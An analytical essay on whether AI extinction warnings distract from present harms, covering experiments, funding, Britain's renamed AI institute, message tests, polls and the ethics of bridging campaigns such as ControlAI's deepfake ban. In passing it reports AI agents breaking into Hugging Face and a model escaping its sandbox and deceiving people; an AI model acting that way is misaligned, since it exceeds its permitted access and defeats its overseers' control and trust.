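These experiments are good evidence about a narrow question. Participants read a few headlines once and answered a survey soon afterwards, so the results don't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants could also rate both discrimination and extinction as serious risks without having to divide limited time between them, as campaigners do. The attention version of the distraction claim is partly about editors who have room for one story on AI and choose the more frightening one, but Hoes and Gilardi chose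 what participants read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than in the title of her paper, saying that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, likewise treats the experiments as evidence only that warnings about extinction don't distract individuals. It leaves open whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

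Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI hype who co-writes *AI Snake Oil*, said in response to the experiments that he had been wrong to think warnings about extinction distract from present harms, and that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the claim was wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because the safety and ethics communities had often benefited from each other's work while mostly refusing to cooperate. His change of mind gives his opinion some weight, but it is a judgement about politics rather than a measurement.

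### Searches and followers after the spring of 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who said he stood closer to the existential-risk side looked for signs that the year's publicity about extinction had hurt work on present harms. He collected five kinds of evidence: Google searches, Twitter followers, grants, new policies, and a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each weak on its own but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction claim.

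The search data began in January 2022 and covered 14 topics, including "algorithmic bias", Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute. He estimated how searches for each topic moved with searches about existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. He found no clear effect for ten topics. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose when interest in existential risk rose. Searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. He treated copyright as the only possible exception to his conclusion, but "AI ethics" is also an exception according to his figures.

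His method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, which he admitted was unrealistic. For example, a new OpenAI model could lead people to search for extinction and Emily Bender at the same time. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI, so the fall in those searches is weak evidence.

Critics of AI companies also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each saw a sudden jump. This is evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction silenced them, but some of the new followers may have been drawn by the argument about extinction. A journalist who quotes Bender because she called extinction a fantasy draws attention to her but not to the harms she would rather discuss.

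The comparison with environmentalism was the weakest of the five. People sometimes say that nobody accuses those who fear climate catastrophe of distracting from habitat loss or overfishing. The researcher who collected the evidence doubted this, because most environmentalists care about both kinds of problem, and the few who care about only one do complain. Air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, so perhaps more environmentalists should complain that fear of climate catastrophe distracts from present harms.

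### Has the money gone elsewhere?

The largest AI ethics funders kept supporting the field in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over what period.

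These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but little else. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on the August 2023 grants before the publicity. Two well-known recipients can't represent a whole field. Above all, donors might have given even more if nobody had talked about extinction.

Some critics are concerned about a different kind of money, the capital that they say talk of extinction draws into AI companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a version of this argument in which the global South bears the cost of that investment. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm. They also question whether more investment would distract anyone from present harms. An investment boom puts AI into more offices and hospitals, where its faults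 may become harder to ignore.

The claim that warnings about extinction divert money from work on present harms is untested. Testing it would require the main donors' budgets over several years, along with the applications they rejected and their reasons. Growth in funding for existential-risk work wouldn't show that money had been diverted, because a donor who discovers AI through a warning about extinction may never have considered giving to a civil-rights group.

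### What governments did in 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, was the first large test of the claim about political will. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, which it should have neglected if warnings about extinction had drawn Washington's attention away from present harms. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference. Introducing a bill is easy, so these bills are better evidence of what legislators wanted to be seen working on than of what they were prepared to pass.

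Britain's AI Safety Summit, held that November, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could better address bias and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if they do so. In February 2024, a House of Lords committee shared the critics' worry, warning that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

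The two concerns may have helped each other in the case of the EU AI Act, as a student project from late 2023 argued. It pointed out that people who disagree about the chance of extinction can still agree that developers should have to show they have taken reasonable care, which should be easy if their system is harmless. According to the project, a group of members of the European Parliament doubted the pause letter's claims about extinction but responded with their own letter calling for action, which may have sped up the law's passage.

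In the project's survey of 82 people, those who answered questions about AI safety first were slightly more supportive of policies against AI bias. This agrees with the much larger experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, though the sample is too small to prove much.

The Act is weaker evidence about attention than it seems. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, long before the extinction statement, and the draft already included rules on discrimination. Those rules were still there two years later, so the alarm had not displaced them, but this doesn't show that the alarm strengthened them. The claim that it "may have hurried the law along" is a guess about what legislators would otherwise have done. Other laws, such as those on licensing, can bring the two concerns into conflict.

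The evidence from 2023 suggests that legislators who heard about extinction could still write rules about bias. But policies can disappear for reasons unrelated to either community. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, including its protections for civil liberties, and a few weeks later a British minister changed the remit of an institute that both communities had reason to value.

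### How bias left the remit of Britain's AI institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when fear of extinction was at its height. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. A longer policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four subjects for its first tests:

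- whether a model could help criminals or people who want to build weapons
- effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination
- whether a model's safeguards would hold
- whether a model might escape human control

When it was founded, the institute was evidence against the claim that warning about extinction distracts from present harms. Worry about extinction had helped create a well-funded public laboratory whose tasks included work on discrimination. The institute also invited researchers to apply for grants on such subjects.

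On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but would study "the most serious risks", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

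Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that its focus had been security from the start. Both claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy paper. The staff may have spent most of their time on security all along, but in that case the government had promised work on discrimination that the institute never made a priority.

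Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that dropping the focus on bias could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) did name a plan. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The scheme ended the following month. The department's own account, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (DSIT, 2025), puts its total funding at just over £465,000, shared among four projects. One tested nine language models on nearly identical CVs with different applicant names, and found racial and gender bias.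 One model favoured Black applicants for a job in human resources and Asian applicants for a job in software engineering. Another project worked on a system for predicting cardiac arrest in hospital, which was less accurate for patients with short medical records.

By comparison, the AI Security Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing by May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. That is more than 700 times the fairness scheme's budget. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The comparison is partly unfair, because the scheme was only part of the government's work on bias and testing powerful models is expensive. It also doesn't show that anyone moved money from one to the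 other, though it does show that the scheme's budget could have replaced very little of the institute's funding.

Some work on fairness continues elsewhere in government. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (Tennison, 2026) describes a pilot panel of outside experts that began meeting in March 2026 to advise on the public sector's use of AI, including whether that use is equitable. The panel can question a department that plans to use a chatbot, but it doesn't test the leading models before companies release them.

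### Extinction warnings or a change of politics?

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, attributed the change to Britain's wish to stay close to the new American administration. That same week, both countries had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which mentioned inclusive AI. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety. The Trump administration was hostile to diversity programmes, and many expected it to reject anything that resembled one.

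The wording and timing of the British announcement support Meyer's explanation. A minister who wanted to reassure Washington might add that the institute would not work on freedom of speech, but someone worried about runaway AI would have no particular reason to. Bias stayed in the institute's remit while extinction was in the headlines, and was removed after power had changed hands in both countries. But Meyer was inferring a motive, and Kyle's stated reasons were economic growth, national security and, in his letter, "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

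That last reason fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that participants worried more about present harms than existential ones. Kyle might reply that people can worry about bias and still expect some other body to deal with it.

The institute dropped discrimination as a subject but kept loss of control, which existential-risk advocates care about most. Meyer thought it was no longer focusing on loss of control either, but Kyle's letter mentioned the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves", and the institute's first grant fund under its new name, which offered up to £200,000 per project, included research on keeping highly capable systems under human control. If Meyer had been right, extinction warnings could hardly have caused the change, because their own subject would have been dropped too.

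Some existential-risk advocates say instead that AI ethics damaged their cause in this period, because politicians, especially in Washington, associated the word "safety" with work on bias and came to dislike it. In Britain the damage was mostly limited to the name, since the government dropped the word but kept the research on dangerous capabilities and gave it more money.

A change of politics is the more likely immediate cause, but extinction warnings may have made the change easier. They had helped persuade a government to build an institute around extreme dangers, and a minister who wanted to narrow its work could then leave discrimination out of "the most serious risks". He could use that ranking without fearing extinction himself. But without the warnings, Britain might never have built the institute, and there would have been no work on bias there to drop.

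Talk of extinction may do little to push present harms off the agenda while there is room for both, but it may determine which is dropped when politicians want to cut. This is the version of the distraction claim that remains plausible, though evidence from one country can't establish it. Australia, Canada, France, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, and researchers could check whether those that faced no pressure from Washington kept discrimination in their remit. In the meantime, an existential-risk organisation that supports such an institute can address the suspicion by objecting publicly when a minister removes bias from the institute's work.

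## Which messages win support, and for what?

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms. Existential-risk advocates must still decide what to mention first when they have a minute with a voter. In November 2025, three organisations published a test in which messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff at AI labs warned publicly that AI might kill everyone, and polls found that most Americans took the danger seriously.

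Some of these studies measured how worried people were, others which message would make them act, and others which laws they would support. A finding about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

### The message test of 2025

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times. A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling. A score of zero means they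 did both about equally often.

The message about jobs scored highest, followed by the one about children. The message about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, it came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

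Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," the only one of the 18 messages that the paper's text quotes, pulled the mental health average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a message's theme mattered more than its style. That may be true of jobs and children, but a better message about extinction might have done better.

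It is also unclear what the scores measure. Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. But they also describe respondents as choosing the most "compelling" message. Finding a message compelling is different from acting on it, and respondents were not given a petition to sign. Because MaxDiff only compares messages with one another, some message would have come last even if all 18 had persuaded nearly everyone.

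The researchers' own focus groups give reason for caution about the winning message. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The organisations behind the test were the Seismic Foundation, which works on public opinion about AI, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and Blue State, a campaign agency. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their finding that this message did not persuade others is more credible. But Seismic had already titled a report "AI vs. Everything We Care About", and Blue State stands to gain if existing campaigns turn out to be ineffective.

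The result is less helpful to an alliance with the AI ethics community than it first appears. Inequality, the theme closest to that community's concerns, also scored poorly, and the test did not cover discrimination or surveillance. Elsewhere in the paper, Trippenbach and colleagues say that stories of AI bias may seem as abstract to most people as stories of extinction. A campaigner who followed their advice would approach unions and parents' groups before approaching the researchers who attend FAccT.

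### Who is supposed to be receptive?

Trippenbach and colleagues also used a June 2025 Seismic survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. On each of 15 questions, respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements. A statistical model then sorted the respondents into 20 segments, and the researchers chose two as the best audiences for a campaign.

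"Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily, are highly educated and often protest. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are richer, slightly older and socially progressive. They worry less about their own jobs and more about society, and 60% say there is too little regulation of AI. Extrapolating to the five countries puts the two segments at 20.2 million and 31.2 million people, respectively.

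The researchers chose these segments partly because their members were worried about AI and politically active. This is a sensible way to find likely volunteers, but it doesn't show that these people respond better to messages about jobs than to messages about extinction, because the message test came four months later and used a different, US-only sample. World Guardians may be an exception to the advice, because they tend to see AI as adding to dangers such as war and climate change.

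### What changed in the summer of 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the weakness of extinction messages partly on psychology. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. An apparent exception is the 1983 film *The Day After*, which changed opinion about nuclear war. They think it did so because millions of viewers remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once people can point to a real event.

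Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious fit this prediction. In its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI. In a dial test, people typically turn a dial as they listen to show how much they like what they hear. The July script supported the case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them.

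Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, harm to children and privacy, then describing the break-in, then future catastrophes, and finally the laws that might prevent them. But Engagious doesn't report the number of participants, name a sponsor, or give a figure for the effect it calls "sizable". The August script had other changes too, including an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and a claim that AI is dehumanising in place of the claim that it makes people dumber. Engagious also doesn't describe a group that heard about catastrophe first, so the recommended order is still a hypothesis.

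Four national polls came in September, soon after the warnings by laboratory staff. One was a Public First survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). The others were CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos survey described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

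| Poll | Concern | Support for action |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, 13–15 September | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity | 48% wanted to pause development |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people | Most wanted to slow AI, and very few wanted to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm | 55% thought slowing down would be good, and 13% bad |
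| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 86% wanted independent safety standards, even if they slowed development |

These figures don't show that extinction has overtaken jobs or children as a theme, because none of the headline questions made people choose between them. Quinnipiac did ask respondents to compare two dangers, and 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News found the same order. An earlier YouGov survey, from March, covered many concerns, but its questions were about technology in general. In that survey, 41% worried that a technology would end the human race, compared with 79% who worried about children's development, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance.

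Extinction most likely became more believable to the public over the summer without becoming its main worry about AI. The high figures for privacy and surveillance matter because both issues are central to AI ethics, and Trippenbach and colleagues left them out of their test.

### Why concern is not the same as support

Concern is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure and perhaps the least informative. In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 56% of respondents worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but 52% worried that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason. Anyone worried about the first should also be worried about the second, so mentioning AI must have led some people to report more worry than they otherwise would.

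People can also worry about AI but give it little thought. Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 political issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year. Polls that cover only AI can't show how much it matters to people compared with rent or health care.

Much less is known about willingness to act. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Polls had found for years that around 60% of the public worried about losing control of AI, so that worry alone had not produced a large protest. Trippenbach and colleagues offer Google searches as another sign of engagement, though searching for a topic takes much less commitment than contacting a legislator. Searches for "AI extinction" rose only slightly after the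 extinction statement of 2023, whereas a teenager's suicide in 2025, after long conversations with a chatbot, produced a surge in searches for both "AI suicide" and "AI regulation".

Support for a measure depends on how much people would have to give up for it. Almost everyone supports safety standards. Support for stopping development varies with the question asked. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, while 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and very few people told CBS News that they wanted to stop AI altogether. A campaigner who cites the 86% figure as support for a halt would be misusing it.

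People's answers to hypothetical questions may also change once the harm arrives. The magazine The Argument polled voters and found that they opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

### Does support transfer from one cause to another?

Many existential-risk advocates hope that people who join a campaign over jobs or child safety will later support measures against extinction. Nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Measuring this would require following recruits over time and comparing them with similar people the campaign never reached.

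Trippenbach and colleagues argue for such a transfer but do not claim to have shown it. In their example, public anger over a child's suicide linked to a chatbot could lead legislators to require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability, and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda. They also warn that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent extinction.

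That argument relies on building institutions, not on changing people's minds. If parents demand safety tests, the testing agency can become useful against extinction risk even if those parents never think about extinction. The argument is strongest for measures that address both the parents' concerns and extinction risk, such as audits, and weakest for measures that address only one. Anger about chatbots gives a parent no obvious reason to support licences for the largest training runs.

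Messages about jobs are less promising than messages about children. Blue Rose tested a video that promised anyone who loses work to AI a new job, protected income up to $250,000, health care and housing, all paid for by the companies and billionaires who profit. A government could do all of this while laboratories went on building more powerful systems. Protecting jobs might even conflict with halting AI development, because AI investment is boosting the American economy and an abrupt halt could cost jobs. Workers who had joined the campaign to protect their jobs would then have reason to oppose a halt.

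CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about AI in other ways. This is consistent with concern about jobs spreading to other AI issues, but a generally gloomy person would give both answers without one belief causing the other.

The most useful evidence suggests that, for some laws, advocates may not need the transfer at all. In the July groups, Engagious found that participants supported six measures whether or not they feared catastrophe:

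- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

At least the first four could help prevent the disasters that existential-risk advocates fear. People who supported them without sharing that fear did what advocates of joint action want AI ethics researchers to do. This does not settle whether it is honest to recruit people without mentioning extinction.

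The groups were an easy test, though. Engagious also played them a "techno-optimistic" script, but participants didn't believe its promises of miracles in medicine and food production. An industry lobbyist would more likely argue that regulation helps China, a worry that some conservative men raised themselves.

An organisation with a child-safety petition could run a better test cheaply. It could invite a random half of its new signatories to join a follow-up campaign, then survey both halves six months later about audits, licensing and a pause. If the invited half were no keener on licensing than the other half, advocates would have much less reason to hope that support for child safety carries over to other AI policies.

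### The case for "normies"

In the spring of 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI politics, published the fullest recent case for a broad movement. Its reporter Celia Ford argues that AI safety advocates spent years talking to executives and officials in private while industry lobbyists and populist politicians took charge of the public debate. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told her that Congress would act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turned up would determine what it did.

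McCoy wants to put the people AI has hurt most at the centre of the movement because he thinks they will fight hardest. He calls lost jobs and surveillance "symptoms" of the unaccountable power of a few investors and executives. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, is more open about his tactics. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks the movement must "take side roads" through worries about children and data centres.

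Ford also interviewed Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes a popular movement. Leicht thinks the causes that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, often make poor policy. He also fears that an "omnicause", a movement that takes up everyone's grievances at once, would drop extinction risk when laws were being written and could damage the credibility of AI safety experts.

McCoy predicts that extinction could disappear from legislation if advocates stay out of mass politics, while Leicht predicts that it could disappear if they join it. The polls can't settle this, because the outcome depends on how legislators bargain. Ford supports McCoy by saying that extinction already ranks last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group, but this overstates what Trippenbach and colleagues found.

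Some commenters at Transformer objected on other grounds. One argued that unemployment is a problem for AI governance, not AI safety, and that "center the most impacted" makes no sense for a danger that would kill everyone. The second point is fair when applied to extinction, but it doesn't answer McCoy, who was explaining who would campaign hardest.

### Would borrowed causes make the issue partisan?

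Another reader warned that building a movement from left-wing causes would make AI safety a left-wing issue, leaving the movement with little influence over a Republican administration. He thought both mass unemployment and extinction could alarm the populist right if campaigners described them in the right's own terms.

So far the public is less divided than this objection suggests, and anger at AI companies is evidently not confined to the left. Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little about AI, and CBS News found that opinions did not closely follow party. Researchers at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank, found that one of the two statements with the highest net agreement, of those they tested, was that AI is turning against the working man and installing a rich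 and powerful elite.

Concern about AI is higher on the left than on the right, however. In the Politico poll, 72% of people on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 58% of the left and 44% of the right wanted a pause. In June, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried about someone in their household losing a job to AI, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The widest gap is in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

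Blue Rose shows how a message could widen these gaps. It compared more than 1,000 political videos by how much they increased support for Democrats, and populist videos about AI did better than those on other topics. That result is good news for a Democratic candidate, but an existential-risk organisation that needs Republican votes should be wary of using the same videos.

This makes an alliance with AI ethics awkward, because Republican politicians would probably reject that field's work on discrimination more readily than any other part of it. One answer is to run separate campaigns for the same law. Civil-rights groups could argue for audits because of biased lending, and conservatives because of China or children's safety, without a shared manifesto. The Engagious results offer some support for this approach, since conservative participants disliked "more regulation" as a general idea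 but accepted specific measures. Nobody has yet shown voters the same audit bill with different sets of endorsements to see whose support it loses.

### How would AI ethics researchers react?

None of these studies tested a message on AI ethics professionals, who differ from the public in ways that could reverse the results. Most of Engagious' participants were hearing about the Hugging Face break-in for the first time, whereas AI ethics writers already knew the details. A script about a model that escaped its "sandbox" and deceived people helped persuade conservative voters, but Nguyen and colleagues objected to this kind of story.

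Warnings from Altman and Amodei would probably win even less support from this audience than from conservatives, given how critics reacted to the executives' signatures in 2023. In Quinnipiac's poll of the public, 74% of respondents also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The nearest available evidence about professionals is Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 AI researchers, but it was about collaboration and didn't test any appeals. A simple experiment could test them directly. Researchers would send AI ethics specialists one of two letters at random, both asking for support for the same audit law. Both letters would identify the sender and discuss discrimination and corporate accountability, but only one would also give the extinction argument. Researchers would then compare the share of recipients who signed each version. If 45% signed one and 30% the other, the experiment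 would need about 320 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as Bo and colleagues surveyed.

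## When does a bridging message mislead?

Engagious found that some voters will support incident reporting or export controls even if they don't fear a catastrophe. An existential-risk advocate could therefore win their support without mentioning extinction, and he could try the same approach with an AI ethics researcher. Whether that is honest depends on what he says, what he leaves out, and what she takes him to mean. Existential-risk advocates have argued about this mostly among themselves, and one of their angriest disputes is about a campaign to ban deepfakes.

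### Lies, exaggerations and hidden motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. A campaigner who invents a statistic has lied even if the number turns out to be right, but repeating a wrong number in good faith isn't lying.

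Many misleading messages are not lies in this sense. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call her answer a palter or a false implicature. People can also deceive by saying nothing.

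Lying also differs from deceiving because a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, whereas deception requires somebody to hold a false belief. Many philosophers also say that deception must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief either on purpose or by accident.

A bridging message can mislead in at least five ways. The examples come from an imaginary campaign for audits, run by a group whose main aim is to prevent extinction.

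| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| False statement | "We take no position on extinction." |
| False implication | "Our staff have spoken at conferences on fairness," when one of them spoke once, about extinction |
| Exaggeration | "Biased software is the gravest danger AI poses" |
| Selective emphasis | A leaflet that covers biased lending and leaves out tests for deceptive models |
| Undisclosed motive | A sincere argument against biased lending from a group that wouldn't otherwise be working on audits |

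Strictly speaking, this exaggeration is a lie, because the group doesn't believe it. Campaigners more often exaggerate by repeating an alarming figure they haven't checked. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition of deception covers some of these cases. Under this definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is.

Selective emphasis misleads when readers will assume something false about what was left out and the writer could have foreseen it. It is often harmless, since no leaflet can mention everything.

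An undisclosed motive is harder to judge because it doesn't weaken an argument. If biased software ruins people's lives, that is true whoever says it. But a possible ally also has to predict what her partner will do when legislators start cutting clauses from the bill, and his motive is good evidence about that. *Motive Matters* illustrates the general problem with someone who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes Black people. Respectable arguments against the policy exist, but without the dislike he would oppose it less strongly or not at all. Wanting to prevent extinction is nothing like racism, and the two cases are similar only in that the reasons a person gives differ from the reasons that move him.

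John Rawls called arguing from the listener's premises "reasoning from conjecture", and the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman has defended it against the objection that it is insincere. Rawls required the speaker to say openly that he doesn't assert the premises himself. An AI safety advocate can meet this condition by telling an AI ethics researcher that audits would serve her aims, but that he supports them for different reasons.

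### Four tests

These distinctions suggest four questions that an advocate can ask before he sends a bridging message:

1. Does he believe each claim at the strength he states it?
2. Would he back the demand if the risk of extinction were nil?
3. Can the audience easily discover his main aim?
4. Would his partner object on learning it?

A message that makes false or exaggerated claims fails the first test and needs rewriting. The test applies equally to warnings about extinction, so a message saying that AI will kill everyone fails if its writer puts the risk at 5%.

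A message that fails both the second and the third test misleads, because the advocate presents a demand he wouldn't otherwise support as his own cause and hides his real aim. Failing the second test is not dishonest in itself, because an advocate can trade support openly, as in the earlier example of a disclosure law, without deceiving anyone.

"Easily" in the third test should mean that a partner learns the aim from the invitation or the campaign's own page. A post on LessWrong doesn't count, since few civil-rights organisations read the site.

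The fourth test is needed because speakers are poor judges of their own half-truths. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly on negotiation. People who paltered, meaning they misled others with true statements, thought this more ethical than lying because what they had said was true. Those they misled, on finding out, judged paltering about as harshly as lying, and more harshly still when it answered a direct question. So an advocate whose partner asks, "Is this really about extinction?" should not reply with a true remark about how much he cares about discrimination.

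These results need some caution. One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, was later accused of falsifying data in other studies, and the paper is listed in *Living #49* from Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data. The experiments also involved bargaining over money, where each side expects some concealment. Coalition partners probably expect more frankness and would be angrier about concealment.

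Some partners would object to any contact with people who fear extinction. The fourth test determines what the advocate must disclose to these partners before they sign, but it doesn't let them veto the campaign.

### The campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI is an advocacy group that now campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined. From December 2023 to June 2024, it campaigned against deepfakes. Its *Campaign Statement* defined these as AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people, made without their consent for sexual imagery, fraud or undermining democracy. The statement said that most AI-generated media was harmless but that deepfakes "must be banned". It said the law should cover the people who make the technology as well as those who spread the results, and it did not mention extinction.

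ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) set out the detailed demands. Making or spreading a deepfake would become a crime, and victims could sue. Developers would have to show that they had taken reasonable steps to stop their models producing sexual or fraudulent deepfakes, that users couldn't easily bypass those steps, and that the training data contained no illegal material. Companies that offered access to the models would have to detect and disrupt attempts to make such deepfakes. The argument for targeting developers was that a few companies supply the systems, while billions of people could use them. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a longer policy paper, argued for the same approach.

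The campaign won wide support. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators endorsed it, and ControlAI led a global coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists some of the members, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Equality Now. In February 2024, more than 300 experts signed an open letter with the same title as ControlAI's demands. Brady (2024) reported in *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats* that the signatories included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for warning about loss of control.

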